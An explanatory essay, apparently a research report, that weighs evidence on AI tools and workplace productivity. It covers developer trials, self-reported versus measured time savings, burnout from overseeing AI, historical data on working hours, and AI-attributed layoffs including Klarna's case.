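Longer hours explain only a small part of this company's gain. Developers were active on about one more day a month, and the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. He and colleagues estimate that the extra days account for at most a fifth of the increase in pull requests, though they had no measure of how hard people worked in each hour. Developers also didn't simply split their work into smaller pull requests, since the median size grew from 35 lines to 61. He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 46% to developers' own adoption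 and use of AI. The rest of the doubling happened for everyone at once, so they can't tell how much of it AI caused.

Quality held up on the available measures. The share of changes that undid an earlier one fell slightly. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, compared with 2.1 times for new features, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. Programmers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a fix than with a new feature. These checks would catch a sudden drop in quality, but not code that becomes gradually harder to understand and maintain. A count of pull requests also leaves out the cost of the tools, which rose sharply. Spending on one of them, Claude Code, went from $42 to $856 a month per developer between July 2025 and April 2026.

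Reviewers in open-source projects have less control over how much code they receive, because anyone can submit it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found that 77.8% of surveyed reviewers had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. About a quarter called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a major problem. Reviewers interviewed or surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) also complained of authors who took too little responsibility for their submissions.

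AI reviewers don't necessarily reduce this work. According to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026), after a project adopted GitHub's AI reviewer, people submitted about 8% more pull requests, automated accounts submitted about 5% more, and the maintainers' overall workload rose. Contributors may have submitted more because they expected a quick response.

*AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) suggests that experienced developers may write less code when they have more to review. It examined Microsoft's open-source projects after GitHub released a preview of its Copilot coding assistant in June 2021, comparing projects in programming languages that Copilot supported with projects in other languages. Core developers reviewed 6.5% more code and made 19% fewer changes of their own,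 while the least active contributors made 43.5% more changes. Submitted code also needed 2.4% more revision.

The extra reviewing alone may not explain why core developers wrote so much less. For a 6.5% increase in reviewing to displace 19% of their writing, they would already have had to spend about three-quarters of their time reviewing, assuming each review took as long as before. The tools were very basic by today's standards, so the effect may now be larger or smaller.

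Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed 95 engineers twice, six months apart. The engineers said their work had shifted from writing code to directing, checking and correcting AI-written code. They consistently felt more productive, but their experience of the work got worse.

### Felt speed and measured speed

The best-known comparison of felt and measured speed is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. The researchers recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each one.

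Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time their tasks took by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut the time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

Correction explains part of the slowdown. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Their projects were large and had strict standards, and the developers knew things about the projects that the AI did not. When they could use AI, they also wrote 47% more lines of code relative to the expected length of the task, so measuring productivity by lines of code would have shown a large gain even though the work took longer.

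The developers may have mistaken ease for speed. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and recordings of their screens showed somewhat more idle time. Becker and colleagues considered the evidence for lower effort unclear. But if effort per hour fell by 16%, output per unit of effort would have stayed the same despite the longer hours.

The trial used tools from February to June 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the 19% figure is now out of date. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The original group now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but METR thought the true gain was probably larger because of which developers and tasks had dropped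 out of the study.

By then many developers didn't want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Developers who ran agents often worked on something else while they waited, which made it unclear how much time to count for each task. METR concluded that AI had probably sped up developers by early 2026, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much.

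People sometimes underestimate how much time AI saves them. In an early trial of GitHub Copilot, developers finished a single self-contained task 56% faster but estimated their gain at about 35%, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). Automatic tests showed them when the program worked, so they had little left to check. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), which used simple tasks, participants expected AI to save 55.7 seconds, but it saved 7.5. Because the errors run in both directions, a firm can't correct for them by reducing every self-report by the same amount.

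### Hours saved and value added

Even an accurate estimate of hours saved can overstate the gain. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in one hour that would have taken her 20 by hand. She can truthfully report 19 hours saved. But she would never have built the chart without AI, and if it is worth only two hours of her time, she has gained one hour.

METR (2026) tried to measure this difference in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of their work at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven people reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could examine the public work of two of them and concluded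 that both had overstated the increase. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may lean towards enthusiasts.

Satisfaction with an AI tool is not a reliable measure of the time it saves. In *Beyond the Commit* (2026), 86% of 2,898 engineers said they were satisfied with GitHub Copilot, but around 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week. Nearly 400 were very satisfied with a saving of only half an hour.

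The choice of measure can determine a study's result. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of research on AI coding assistants, found that positive results outnumbered neutral and negative ones, but that the apparent strength of the effect depended partly on how researchers measured productivity. A firm that wanted a fair figure would choose the tasks in advance, record everyone's time on them, including reviewers', and count the repairs to the work a few months later.

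### Gains that survive checking

Some studies have tested whether AI-assisted work creates more work for the next person, and found no evidence that it does. *Echoes of AI* (2025) describes the first randomised trial designed to test whether AI-assisted developers write code that is harder to maintain. When other developers later extended the code, they did not do significantly worse with code written with AI's help. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) contrasts this result with research that links AI to more rework, and suggests that the outcome depends on how a team works. The trial predates the agents of 2026, which can write far more code than their users read.

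Researchers have also found gains in customer support, where a company can see some of its failures quickly because a customer who gets a wrong answer is likely to write again. Chen and Stratton cite the 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond among the evidence that AI raises productivity on specific tasks, and He and colleagues note that the gains in customer support went mainly to less experienced workers. The effect on other people can also be positive, since a novice who gives a better first answer may save time for the customer and for senior colleagues.

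Gains also differ between people who use the same tool. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026), a randomised experiment, found that product managers saved time with AI design tools, mainly on simpler tasks. Professional designers showed no significant saving overall, and saved time only on the most complex task. If product managers start making their own designs, a firm calculating the time saved would need to include the time designers spend correcting those designs.

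People appear to need less time to get the same result with newer models. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned them one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 or the later Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The task had a measurable result, so participants couldn't look faster by doing it badly. But this was a small pilot on one task, and it compared only two AI models, so it can't show how much faster people work with either model than without AI.

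The best models still produce work that needs correcting. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real work tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its own employees, including the two that lead its index of benchmark results. A firm that chose a model by its benchmark scores could therefore have more correcting to do than it expected.

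Checking time may also fall more slowly than the error rate. In the model in *Counting the Bandages*, the right amount of checking falls with the logarithm of the AI's error rate. If it takes ten minutes on average to find an error, halving the error rate saves only about seven minutes of checking. A document that needed 40 minutes of checking with the old AI model still needs 33 with a new one that makes half as many errors, even if the draft now takes seconds. It makes sense to stop checking altogether only when errors become rare enough or easy enough to fix.

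## Fatigue and burnout as a delayed cost

Checking AI output takes concentration, and tired people work more slowly or make more mistakes. One participant in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), an interview study, said "I have to work harder, I feel like, with AI". This person felt pressure to do more because AI made more possible, and still had to read every line of its output. In the equation Y = A × E × H × N, working harder raises effort (E) and output (Y) at first. If people can't keep it up, effort falls back and the extra output disappears.

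### Hours and output in munitions factories

Some of the most detailed evidence on long hours comes from British factories in the First World War. In *The Productivity of Working Hours* (2014), the economist John Pencavel analysed records that investigators collected for a government committee on the health of munitions workers. The records covered about 210 people, mostly women, at a large factory in the Midlands. Average hours ranged from 24 to 72.5 a week. Most munitions workers earned piece rates, so factories tracked their output closely.

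Pencavel found that output rose in proportion to hours up to about 49 hours a week. After that, each extra hour added less than the one before, and output peaked at about 63 hours. If one unit is what a worker made in an hour of a short week, his estimates imply roughly this curve for a week of H hours:

output = H, up to 49 hours

output = H − (H − 49)² / 28, above 49 hours

| Hours worked in the week | Output | Output added by one more hour | Average output per hour |
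|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| 49 | 49 | 1 | 1 |
| 56 | 54.3 | 0.5 | 0.97 |
| 63 | 56 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 70 | 54.3 | −0.5 | 0.78 |

Lengthening the working week from 56 to 63 hours added less than two hours' worth of output, and a 70-hour week produced no more than a 56-hour one. For the same weekly hours, output was about 10% lower when people worked on Sunday. Pencavel estimated that 48 hours over six days produced slightly more than 70 hours over seven.

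The upper part of the curve is uncertain because it depends on few observations. Pencavel concluded only that output hardly responds to extra hours above 60. His data on another 43 women, who did heavier work, showed no threshold, but most of them worked 45 hours or less. He also noted that workers who fell ill dropped out of the figures, so the curve may understate the effect of fatigue.

The threshold may differ in other jobs. soon.works' *Does an extra hour of work produce an extra hour of output?* describes a study of a modern call centre in which agents handled about 0.9% more calls when they worked 1% longer in a day, with no sign of a threshold. Nobody has established a threshold for supervising AI. The eight workers in the ten-worker example worked 46 hours a week, below Pencavel's threshold, but they also worked 5% harder in each hour, and his curve doesn't cover a faster pace. If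 the munitions curve applied to an AI startup where people actually work 72 hours a week, output would be no higher than at 54 hours, though writing software is very different from making shells.

The curve relates hours to output in the same week, but fatigue may also carry over into the next. Pencavel (2016), in *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours*, examined hours worked in adjacent weeks. He hypothesised that a long week leaves people too little time to recover, so they perform worse the following week.

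### A gain that lasts one quarter

Suppose ten people make 1,000 units a week, or 13,000 in a 13-week quarter. Their firm introduces an AI tool that has no effect on efficiency, but they work 10% harder in the first quarter while they try it out. In the second quarter they return to their old pace. They take 20 extra days of sick leave between them and spend another 20 working days correcting errors from the first quarter. Each lost day reduces output by 20 units. At the start of the third quarter one person resigns. The job stays empty for eight weeks, and the replacement works at half speed for the remaining five.

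| Quarter | Change from normal output | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First | +1,300 from extra effort | 14,300 |
| Second | −400 from sick leave, −400 from corrections | 12,200 |
| Third | −800 from the vacancy, −250 while the replacement learns | 11,950 |
| Total | −550 | 38,450 |

Over nine months the team makes 1.4% less than it would have without the tool, but a pilot that ended after 13 weeks would show a 10% gain. Even a longer study might miss some of the loss, because output and headcount both fall by a tenth during the vacancy, so output per worker doesn't change. Sick leave and recruitment costs are also usually recorded separately from output.

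This result depends on the invented figures. If nobody had resigned, the team would still have been 500 units ahead after nine months. A short pilot can also understate the benefit of a useful tool, because people are still learning to use it.

### How researchers measure burnout

Wang and Li (2026), in *Workplace AI Usage, Intrinsic Motivation, and Job Burnout*, define burnout as a chronic state with three parts: emotional exhaustion, cynicism about work, and reduced professional efficacy (a poor view of one's own competence and accomplishments). They measured it with a 15-item general version of the Maslach Burnout Inventory, a widely used questionnaire. Participants rated items such as "I feel emotionally drained from my work" from 1 to 7.

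Other questionnaires divide burnout differently. The Copenhagen Burnout Inventory has separate scores for personal, work-related and client-related burnout, while Stanford's Professional Fulfillment Index covers exhaustion and disengagement from other people. Some studies use only one question. The share of people who count as "burned out" therefore depends on the questionnaire and the cut-off.

### BCG's survey of "AI brain fry"

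In January 2026, the consultancy BCG surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026), published in *Harvard Business Review*, reports the results and defines brain fry as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. Of the respondents who used AI at work, 14% said they had experienced it. The share was highest in marketing (25.9%) and lowest in legal and compliance (5.6%), according to HCAMag's *Too much AI causing 'brain fry' among employees*.

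People whose AI tools needed close oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload (Rogelberg, 2026, *'AI brain fry' is real*). Self-reported productivity was higher among people with two or three AI tools than among those with one, but lower among those with four or more. The researchers also warned against using more than three AI agents at once, according to HCAMag. The number of agents is separate from the number of tools, since one person can run many agents in a single tool.

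Workers with brain fry reported 11% more minor errors and 39% more major ones. These percentages compare questionnaire scores, according to Search Engine Journal's *Marketers Report Highest Rates Of AI 'Brain Fry,' Report Finds*, so they don't measure how many more errors workers made. Among people with brain fry, 34% intended to leave their job, compared with 25% of other AI users.

The prevalence figure is also less alarming than it sounds. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that the survey asked whether people had *ever* experienced such fatigue, so one episode would count. The question named AI as the cause, so respondents had to judge whether AI, a deadline or poor sleep had tired them. BCG's researchers recommend that companies redesign jobs and train employees, services that consultancies like BCG sell.

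Even at face value, the figures on quitting imply a much smaller loss than the one in the example. In a team of ten AI users, an average of 1.4 people would have experienced brain fry. If brain fry caused the whole nine-point difference in intention to leave, and everyone who intended to leave did so, it would lead to about one extra resignation for every eight such teams.

Upwork, which runs a marketplace for freelancers, and Asana, which sells software for managing work, have also published surveys about exhaustion among people who use AI. These surveys deserve less weight than studies that follow the same people over time. Both companies sell products they can present as a remedy, and a survey taken at one moment can't show whether people were exhausted before they started using AI.

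### Panels and trials

A panel study avoids part of this problem by questioning the same people repeatedly. Osea Giuntella, Johannes König and Luca Stella used the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey, to study AI and workers' well-being, as the labour economics institute IZA described in 2023. They compared people in occupations with more and less exposure to AI between 2000 and 2020. In an early version of their paper, they reported that job and life satisfaction had fallen among exposed workers but their mental health had not worsened.

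In the version published in 2025, the comparison between occupations no longer showed any harm to well-being or mental health. Workers who reported dealing more with AI still had slightly lower job and life satisfaction, so the result depends on how researchers measure exposure. The data end two years before ChatGPT's release. They are therefore evidence against widespread harm from earlier kinds of AI, but they don't cover people who supervise agents today.

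Wang and Li's panel is much more recent but much smaller. They surveyed 313 Chinese employees who already used AI at work, then surveyed them again a month later. Those who used AI more at the start had slightly higher burnout a month later, after adjustment for their earlier burnout, motivation, age and income. Each additional standard deviation of AI use predicted an increase of 0.11 standard deviations in burnout. AI use explained only about 1% of the variation in later burnout that the other factors left unexplained.

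The association was strongest for reduced professional efficacy, at 0.30 standard deviations, weaker for cynicism, and too small to be statistically significant for emotional exhaustion. If AI had mainly been making people work too hard, one would expect exhaustion to show the clearest effect. People may instead have felt less competent because AI was doing more of their work. Exhaustion may also take longer than a month to build up.

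Most of the trials that measure burnout come from healthcare, and their results suggest that AI reduces it. Many of them test AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. *Artificial intelligence-driven work systems and employee burnout* (Fang, Han and Ma, 2026) reviewed 20 studies that measured burnout or one of its components. The three randomised studies all reported lower burnout or exhaustion.

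However, only one of the three trials is a good test of an AI tool used to do the work. It gave 66 practitioners an AI scribe at randomly assigned times and found less exhaustion and disengagement. Another trial compared two AI scribes, so its randomisation does not show that using a scribe caused the fall in burnout from the starting level. The third tested an AI-tailored programme to help nurses with burnout, rather than a tool for nursing.

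*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) combined three studies of AI scribes and found that the odds of burnout fell by about half. Gong, Bang and Lee rated the certainty of this result as low, and their estimate for a new clinic ranged from a very large fall in the odds to almost a fourfold rise. The clinicians had volunteered to use the tools, and studies rarely followed them for more than three months, so they could miss burnout that develops later.

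In the before-and-after study *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. Clinicians also became more likely to say they could fit in additional patients if urgently needed. If a clinic fills the saved time with more patients, the relief might fade as the workload could return to its old level or rise above it.

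Other clinics have seen less benefit. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* found no significant change in burnout. Frequent users saved an average of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, according to computer logs, although most participants believed they were saving hours each week.

BCG's fatigue figures and the results for scribes could both be right, because a scribe takes over a task that many doctors dislike, while an office worker with several AI tools may have more output to check. In BCG's survey, people who used AI to replace routine tasks had 15% lower burnout scores, though their mental fatigue was no lower. Gong and colleagues found mixed results, and in some cases a higher workload, for AI that reads medical images or advises on clinical decisions, where the doctor still has to judge each suggestion.

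### Other reasons AI users may be exhausted

People may use AI because they are already worn out. Wang and Li tested for this and found that employees with higher burnout used AI more a month later. In their main model, this association (0.14 standard deviations) was slightly stronger than the one between AI use and later burnout, but it was not statistically significant in an alternative model. A heavy workload could also cause both AI use and burnout. Fang and colleagues cite a survey of 6,726 Chinese radiologists in which those who used AI had 20% higher odds of burnout, but hospitals with the longest queues of scans may have had the most reason to buy AI.

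Fear of job loss can also exhaust people, including some who never use AI, and layoffs at their own firm can add to it. In another study that Fang and colleagues reviewed, which covered 303 employees of private Chinese firms, those more conscious of AI as a threat to their jobs reported more emotional exhaustion. Job insecurity and work interfering with family life partly explained the link. This exhaustion may reduce output as much as fatigue from checking AI's work does, but using the tools more slowly would not cure it.

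*AI and Worker Well-Being* (Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) partly separates the effects of using AI from the fear that technology will replace one's work, using a representative survey of 5,742 Finnish employees in 2023. Among employees who used AI themselves, 15.5% had this fear, compared with 5.4% in workplaces without AI. Those who had it were less satisfied with their jobs, whether or not their workplace used AI. After adjustment for differences between workers and jobs, AI users were about as satisfied as other employees and slightly more engaged in their work. But only 9% of respondents used AI themselves, so the survey could have missed a moderate effect on satisfaction.

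*Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit* found a weak association between exposure to AI at work and lower well-being among more than 8,000 employees across the EU. It found no evidence that strain explained the link. Its measure of exposure also included systems that automatically assign tasks or track workers, which many people would find unpleasant even if they had no AI output to check.

Workloads and burnout also change for reasons unrelated to AI. Burnout among US clinicians fell from a peak of 62.8% in 2021 to about 45% in 2023, according to Gong and colleagues, when only 38% of physicians used AI. A hospital that introduced a scribe in those years and compared burnout before and after could have credited the tool with a recovery from the pandemic. That decline was less than one percentage point a month, so it can't explain a fall of 13 points in 30 days, though the novelty of the tool or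 the enthusiasm of volunteers might. BCG's survey has no earlier round, so it can't show whether workers were more tired in January 2026 than before they had AI.

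## Headcount cuts and the output of those who remain

A firm can raise its output per worker just by employing fewer people, as long as output falls by a smaller percentage than headcount. Suppose an insurer has 100 clerks who settle 10,000 claims a week, and it dismisses 20 of them. If software takes over their work, the other 80 still settle 10,000 claims, and output per clerk rises from 100 to 125 claims a week. But most other outcomes for the dismissed clerks' work would produce the same figure without any new technology.

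| What happens to the work of the 20 | Claims per week | Claims per remaining clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Software does it | 10,000 | 125 |
| The other 80 take it on | 10,000 | 125 |
| The office drops training and audits, which took a fifth of everyone's time | 10,000 | 125 |
| An outside contractor does it | 10,000 | 125 |
| There was none, because the office had 20 people too many | 10,000 | 125 |
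| Nobody does it, but the 20 were slow and settled only 60 claims each | 8,800 | 110 |

### Telling a staff cut from automation

If the remaining clerks absorb the work, log-in records and diaries should show longer days, fewer pauses or more cases open at once. If software does the work, the firm should have a record of claims the software settled by itself, and each claim should take fewer minutes of human work. An investigator would need both kinds of record, because a firm can automate some of the departed clerks' work and pass the rest to those who remain.

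Dropped work is harder to detect because the claims still get settled. An office can go without training for a year before anyone notices the resulting mistakes. The best check is to list all the tasks of departing staff before they leave, then see a few months later which are no longer being done. If work has been dropped, backlogs, complaints and repair costs should also rise over time, which they wouldn't if software were doing the work properly.

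One can check whether slow workers left by comparing each remaining clerk's output before and after the cut. In the table's last row, the 80 who stay settled an average of 110 claims a week all along, so they have not become more productive. The bias can also go the other way if a firm asks for volunteers to leave, because its best people can most easily find other jobs and may go first.

Outsourced work appears in the firm's accounts as payments to the contractor. Adding the contractor's hours to the firm's own would remove the apparent productivity gain, unless the contractor is more efficient.

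Firms also end up with more people than they need. They may hire too many in a boom, or they may practise what economists call labour hoarding, keeping staff through a slow period because replacing them later would be expensive. Sceptics in Lichtenberg (2026), *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, argue that bosses keep people for reasons that have little to do with output. Idle time before a cut, or a headcount that had grown faster than output, would suggest that the firm was cutting surplus staff.

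But automation may have created the surplus. Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, found that companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). For example, an office might automate a fifth of its work in 2025 and dismiss nobody until orders fall in 2027. Output per worker would then jump two years after the technology arrived, and an investigator who found idle staff just before the cut might wrongly conclude that the firm had hired too many people.

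### How often employers cite AI

Briggs and his colleague Sarah Dong counted 208,000 announced layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. The total therefore leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, keeps a similar count. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that US employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of the total, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. However, AI's share grew partly because other cuts became rarer. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) puts total cuts in those months at 692,510 in 2026 and 1,170,821 in 2025, so cuts not attributed to AI fell by half. Government accounted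 for about half of that drop, having announced unusually large cuts the year before. If the other cuts had stayed at their 2025 level, AI's share would have been about 11%.

The number of job cuts that employers attribute to AI varies widely from month to month. It fell 97%, from 38,579 in May 2026 to 1,265 in October. In November it rose to 20,992, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), and technology companies no longer made up most of the employers citing AI. The amount of work that AI can do did not fall and rise with these figures, so the count mainly reflects when large companies announce reorganisations. Announcements can also come years before the cuts. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

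A company can blame AI for a layoff without using AI to do the work. Layoffs.fyi, a website that tracks job losses at technology companies, attributed more than 97,000 of 127,000 layoffs in 2026 to AI (TechTarget, 2026). Those 97,000 include people whose employers wanted the money for AI investment or were losing business because of AI. Andy Challenger, an executive at an outplacement firm, said the money for these roles was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the jobs (Lichtenberg). If a software company dismisses 1,000 people to pay for computing power, the remaining staff may have to do their work with no more help from AI than before.

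Companies' answers also depend on who is asking. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers that give notice of a mass layoff to tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to it. In about a year, more than 160 companies filed notices and none ticked the box, according to the National Law Review. AI may not have contributed to these layoffs, but companies also have a reason not to report it. An employer that ticks the box must name the technology, whereas a vague reference to AI in a press release commits it to very little. Connecticut introduced a similar rule in October 2026 and California's takes effect in July 2027, so there will soon be more official answers to compare with what companies tell investors.

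### Cuts made before AI could do the work

"AI washing" means blaming AI for layoffs that would have happened anyway. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026) notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has acknowledged that technology executives often do this. People Managing People reports that in a December 2025 survey by the job-search site Resume.org, 59% of hiring managers said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs because it "plays better with stakeholders" than admitting to financial constraints.

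Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, thinks that large technology companies are blaming AI for job cuts they are making because they hired too many people during and after the pandemic. An executive at one such company told him privately that it was "right-sizing" rather than downsizing, according to 冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*. If Mihov is right, much of the rise in output per worker at these companies comes from cutting surplus staff. But one executive's remark can't show how common this is.

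Other companies cut jobs because they expect AI to do the work later. Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan surveyed 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries for the Return on AI Institute. Only 2% said their organisation had made large cuts tied to AI it was already using, while nearly 90% had reduced or frozen hiring in anticipation of future gains, according to HRTechCube's *Study*. Human Resources Director's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential* reports that 60% had cut staff in anticipation, and that the survey report concluded such cuts were thirty times as common as cuts based on real use.

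That ratio is probably too high. The 2% includes only large cuts, while the 60% appears to include small ones and some that were only planned. The 60% is also hard to reconcile with McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, in which only 14% of respondents in 2026 said that AI had reduced their organisation's headcount over the previous year, and two-thirds reported little or no change. In October 2025, Goldman's investment bankers said that 11% of their clients were cutting jobs because of AI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Goldman Sachs survey says only 11% of companies are actively linking layoffs*).

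In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents predicted that AI would reduce headcount within a year, more than twice the share who later reported a reduction. In 2026, 39% predicted a reduction in the year ahead. If managers plan staffing around such forecasts and the tools do less than expected, the remaining employees will have to do the rest of the work.

Some employers have reversed their cuts. In a survey by the outplacement firm Careerminds, nearly a third of employers said they had rehired for 25% to 50% of the roles they had cut, and 35.6% said they had rehired for more than half. Leaders told Careerminds that the AI tools needed more human involvement than they had expected, though a growing company might need those roles again even if its AI worked well.

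Gartner, a research and advisory firm, surveyed 350 executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. Although 80% reported workforce reductions, Gartner found no link between cutting staff and earning more from AI projects (Angelo, 2026). One would expect such a link if AI were doing the work of the people who left. Its absence is weak evidence against automation, however, because a company that keeps its staff can also profit from AI by producing more.

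### Jobs that AI does replace

AI washing can't easily explain why the losses are concentrated in the occupations whose tasks AI does best. Goldman's economists found weaker employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. Industries that had adopted more AI also had slower payroll growth outside manufacturing and higher unemployment, a statistically significant relationship. In December 2025, Goldman still described AI's role in layoffs across the economy as modest and unproven, according to *What CEOs say about AI and what they mean about layoffs* (Lichtenberg, 2025). By August 2026, it considered the effect on hiring "clearly visible", though limited to a few industries and groups of workers (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*).

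Young people have been affected most. Researchers at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab estimated in August 2026 that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been (reported in Faisal, 2026, *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*).

Official counts of AI-attributed layoffs may therefore be either too low or too high. Goldman's count of 208,000 layoffs over 42 months averages about 5,000 a month, but in June 2026 its economists estimated that AI was reducing employment in affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month. Much of the reduction must come from jobs that employers never filled, which companies don't have to announce.

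These employment figures don't prove that AI is doing the work, because employers who expect AI to take over customer service would also stop hiring for it. Employment would change in the same way at first, and only data on the firms' output, backlogs and working hours could distinguish the two cases.

A few companies have described replacing staff with AI more directly. Hewlett Packard Enterprise has put AI agents into its finance department, where they are already displacing staff, according to Forrester's *Is AI Coming For Your Team Next?*. But the company's 2,500 job cuts were part of a broader cost-cutting effort, so the agents may not account for all of them. Salesforce's chief executive said in 2025 that AI had allowed the company to cut 4,000 jobs "because I need less heads", according to a CNBC report cited in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026). If these companies' customers get the same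 service and the remaining staff work no harder, the productivity gain is real.

### Klarna's customer service

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, made one of the earliest and most widely reported claims of this kind. In 2024 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told shareholders that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 employees. Klarna's own staff had fallen from 5,000 to 3,800 in a year, and he hoped to reduce it to 2,000, largely thanks to AI, according to Finextra.

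The 700 were separate from the 1,200 employees who left Klarna's payroll. In *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*, Sequoia Capital, an investor in Klarna, describes the 700 as full-time contractors and estimates that replacing them saved about $40 million a year, or $57,000 each. As contractors, they weren't among Klarna's 5,000 employees. The 1,200 employees left voluntarily, and Klarna did not replace them.

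Siemiatkowski went further in February 2025 and said that AI could already do all human jobs. By May he had changed his mind about customer service. He told Bloomberg that Klarna had focused too much on cost, and that the result was "lower quality". According to The Independent, the company began a trial in which people answered customers remotely "in an Uber type of setup", and planned for these remote workers eventually to replace the "few thousand human agents" it still employed through outside firms.

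A few thousand people were still answering customers, so the assistant had taken over only part of the work. If between 2,000 and 4,000 agents remained, 700 was about 15% to 26% of the original number of agents. Lower quality also reduces usable output. If the AI's mistakes led to enough follow-up messages to keep 140 agents busy, the assistant would have replaced 560 people instead of 700. Unhappy customers who didn't write back would reduce the benefit further.

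Klarna kept using AI and did not restore its old staffing levels. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company was still not replacing employees who left, apart from hiring freelance customer-service agents. Revenue rose by 12% in the third quarter of 2026 (Retail-News, *Payment*, 2026) to $1.01 billion (wallstreetONLINE, *Klarna wächst rasant*, 2026), and the net loss narrowed. This is evidence that the smaller staff had not crippled the company. But the growth came from a larger volume of payments, which is weak evidence of how well Klarna answers its customers or how hard its remaining employees work.

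### Revenue per employee as a boast

Companies that have reduced their staff like to tell investors about their revenue per employee, which is easy to calculate and usually rises after a layoff. Unlike output per worker, it goes up when a company raises its prices, and it includes the value of everything the company buys from others, such as contractors' work and AI services.

At constant revenue, a fall in staff from 5,000 to 3,800 would have raised Klarna's revenue per employee by 32%. Revenue per person, including outsourced agents, would have risen by only 18% if the company had used 3,000 agents both before and after, and by 28% if their number had fallen from 3,700 to 3,000. Revenue per employee would have risen by 32% in both cases because it excludes outsourced staff. It therefore would not reflect the $40 million saving on contractors, which is the part of Klarna's story with the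 clearest link to AI.

The timing of a layoff can also distort revenue per employee. Suppose a company earns $500 million in a year with 1,000 employees, then dismisses 200 of them at the end of December. Dividing the year's revenue by the remaining 800 gives $625,000 per employee, a quarter more than the actual $500,000. Using average headcount over the year would avoid this, and value added per hour worked, including contractors' hours, would be a better measure still.

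Mark Ma, a professor of business at the University of Pittsburgh, and his colleagues analysed about 10,000 transcripts of calls with investors. They found that managers were consistently optimistic about AI, but that their optimism had no significant relationship with their companies' productivity (Ma, 2026, *90% of executives say AI hasn’t boosted productivity*).

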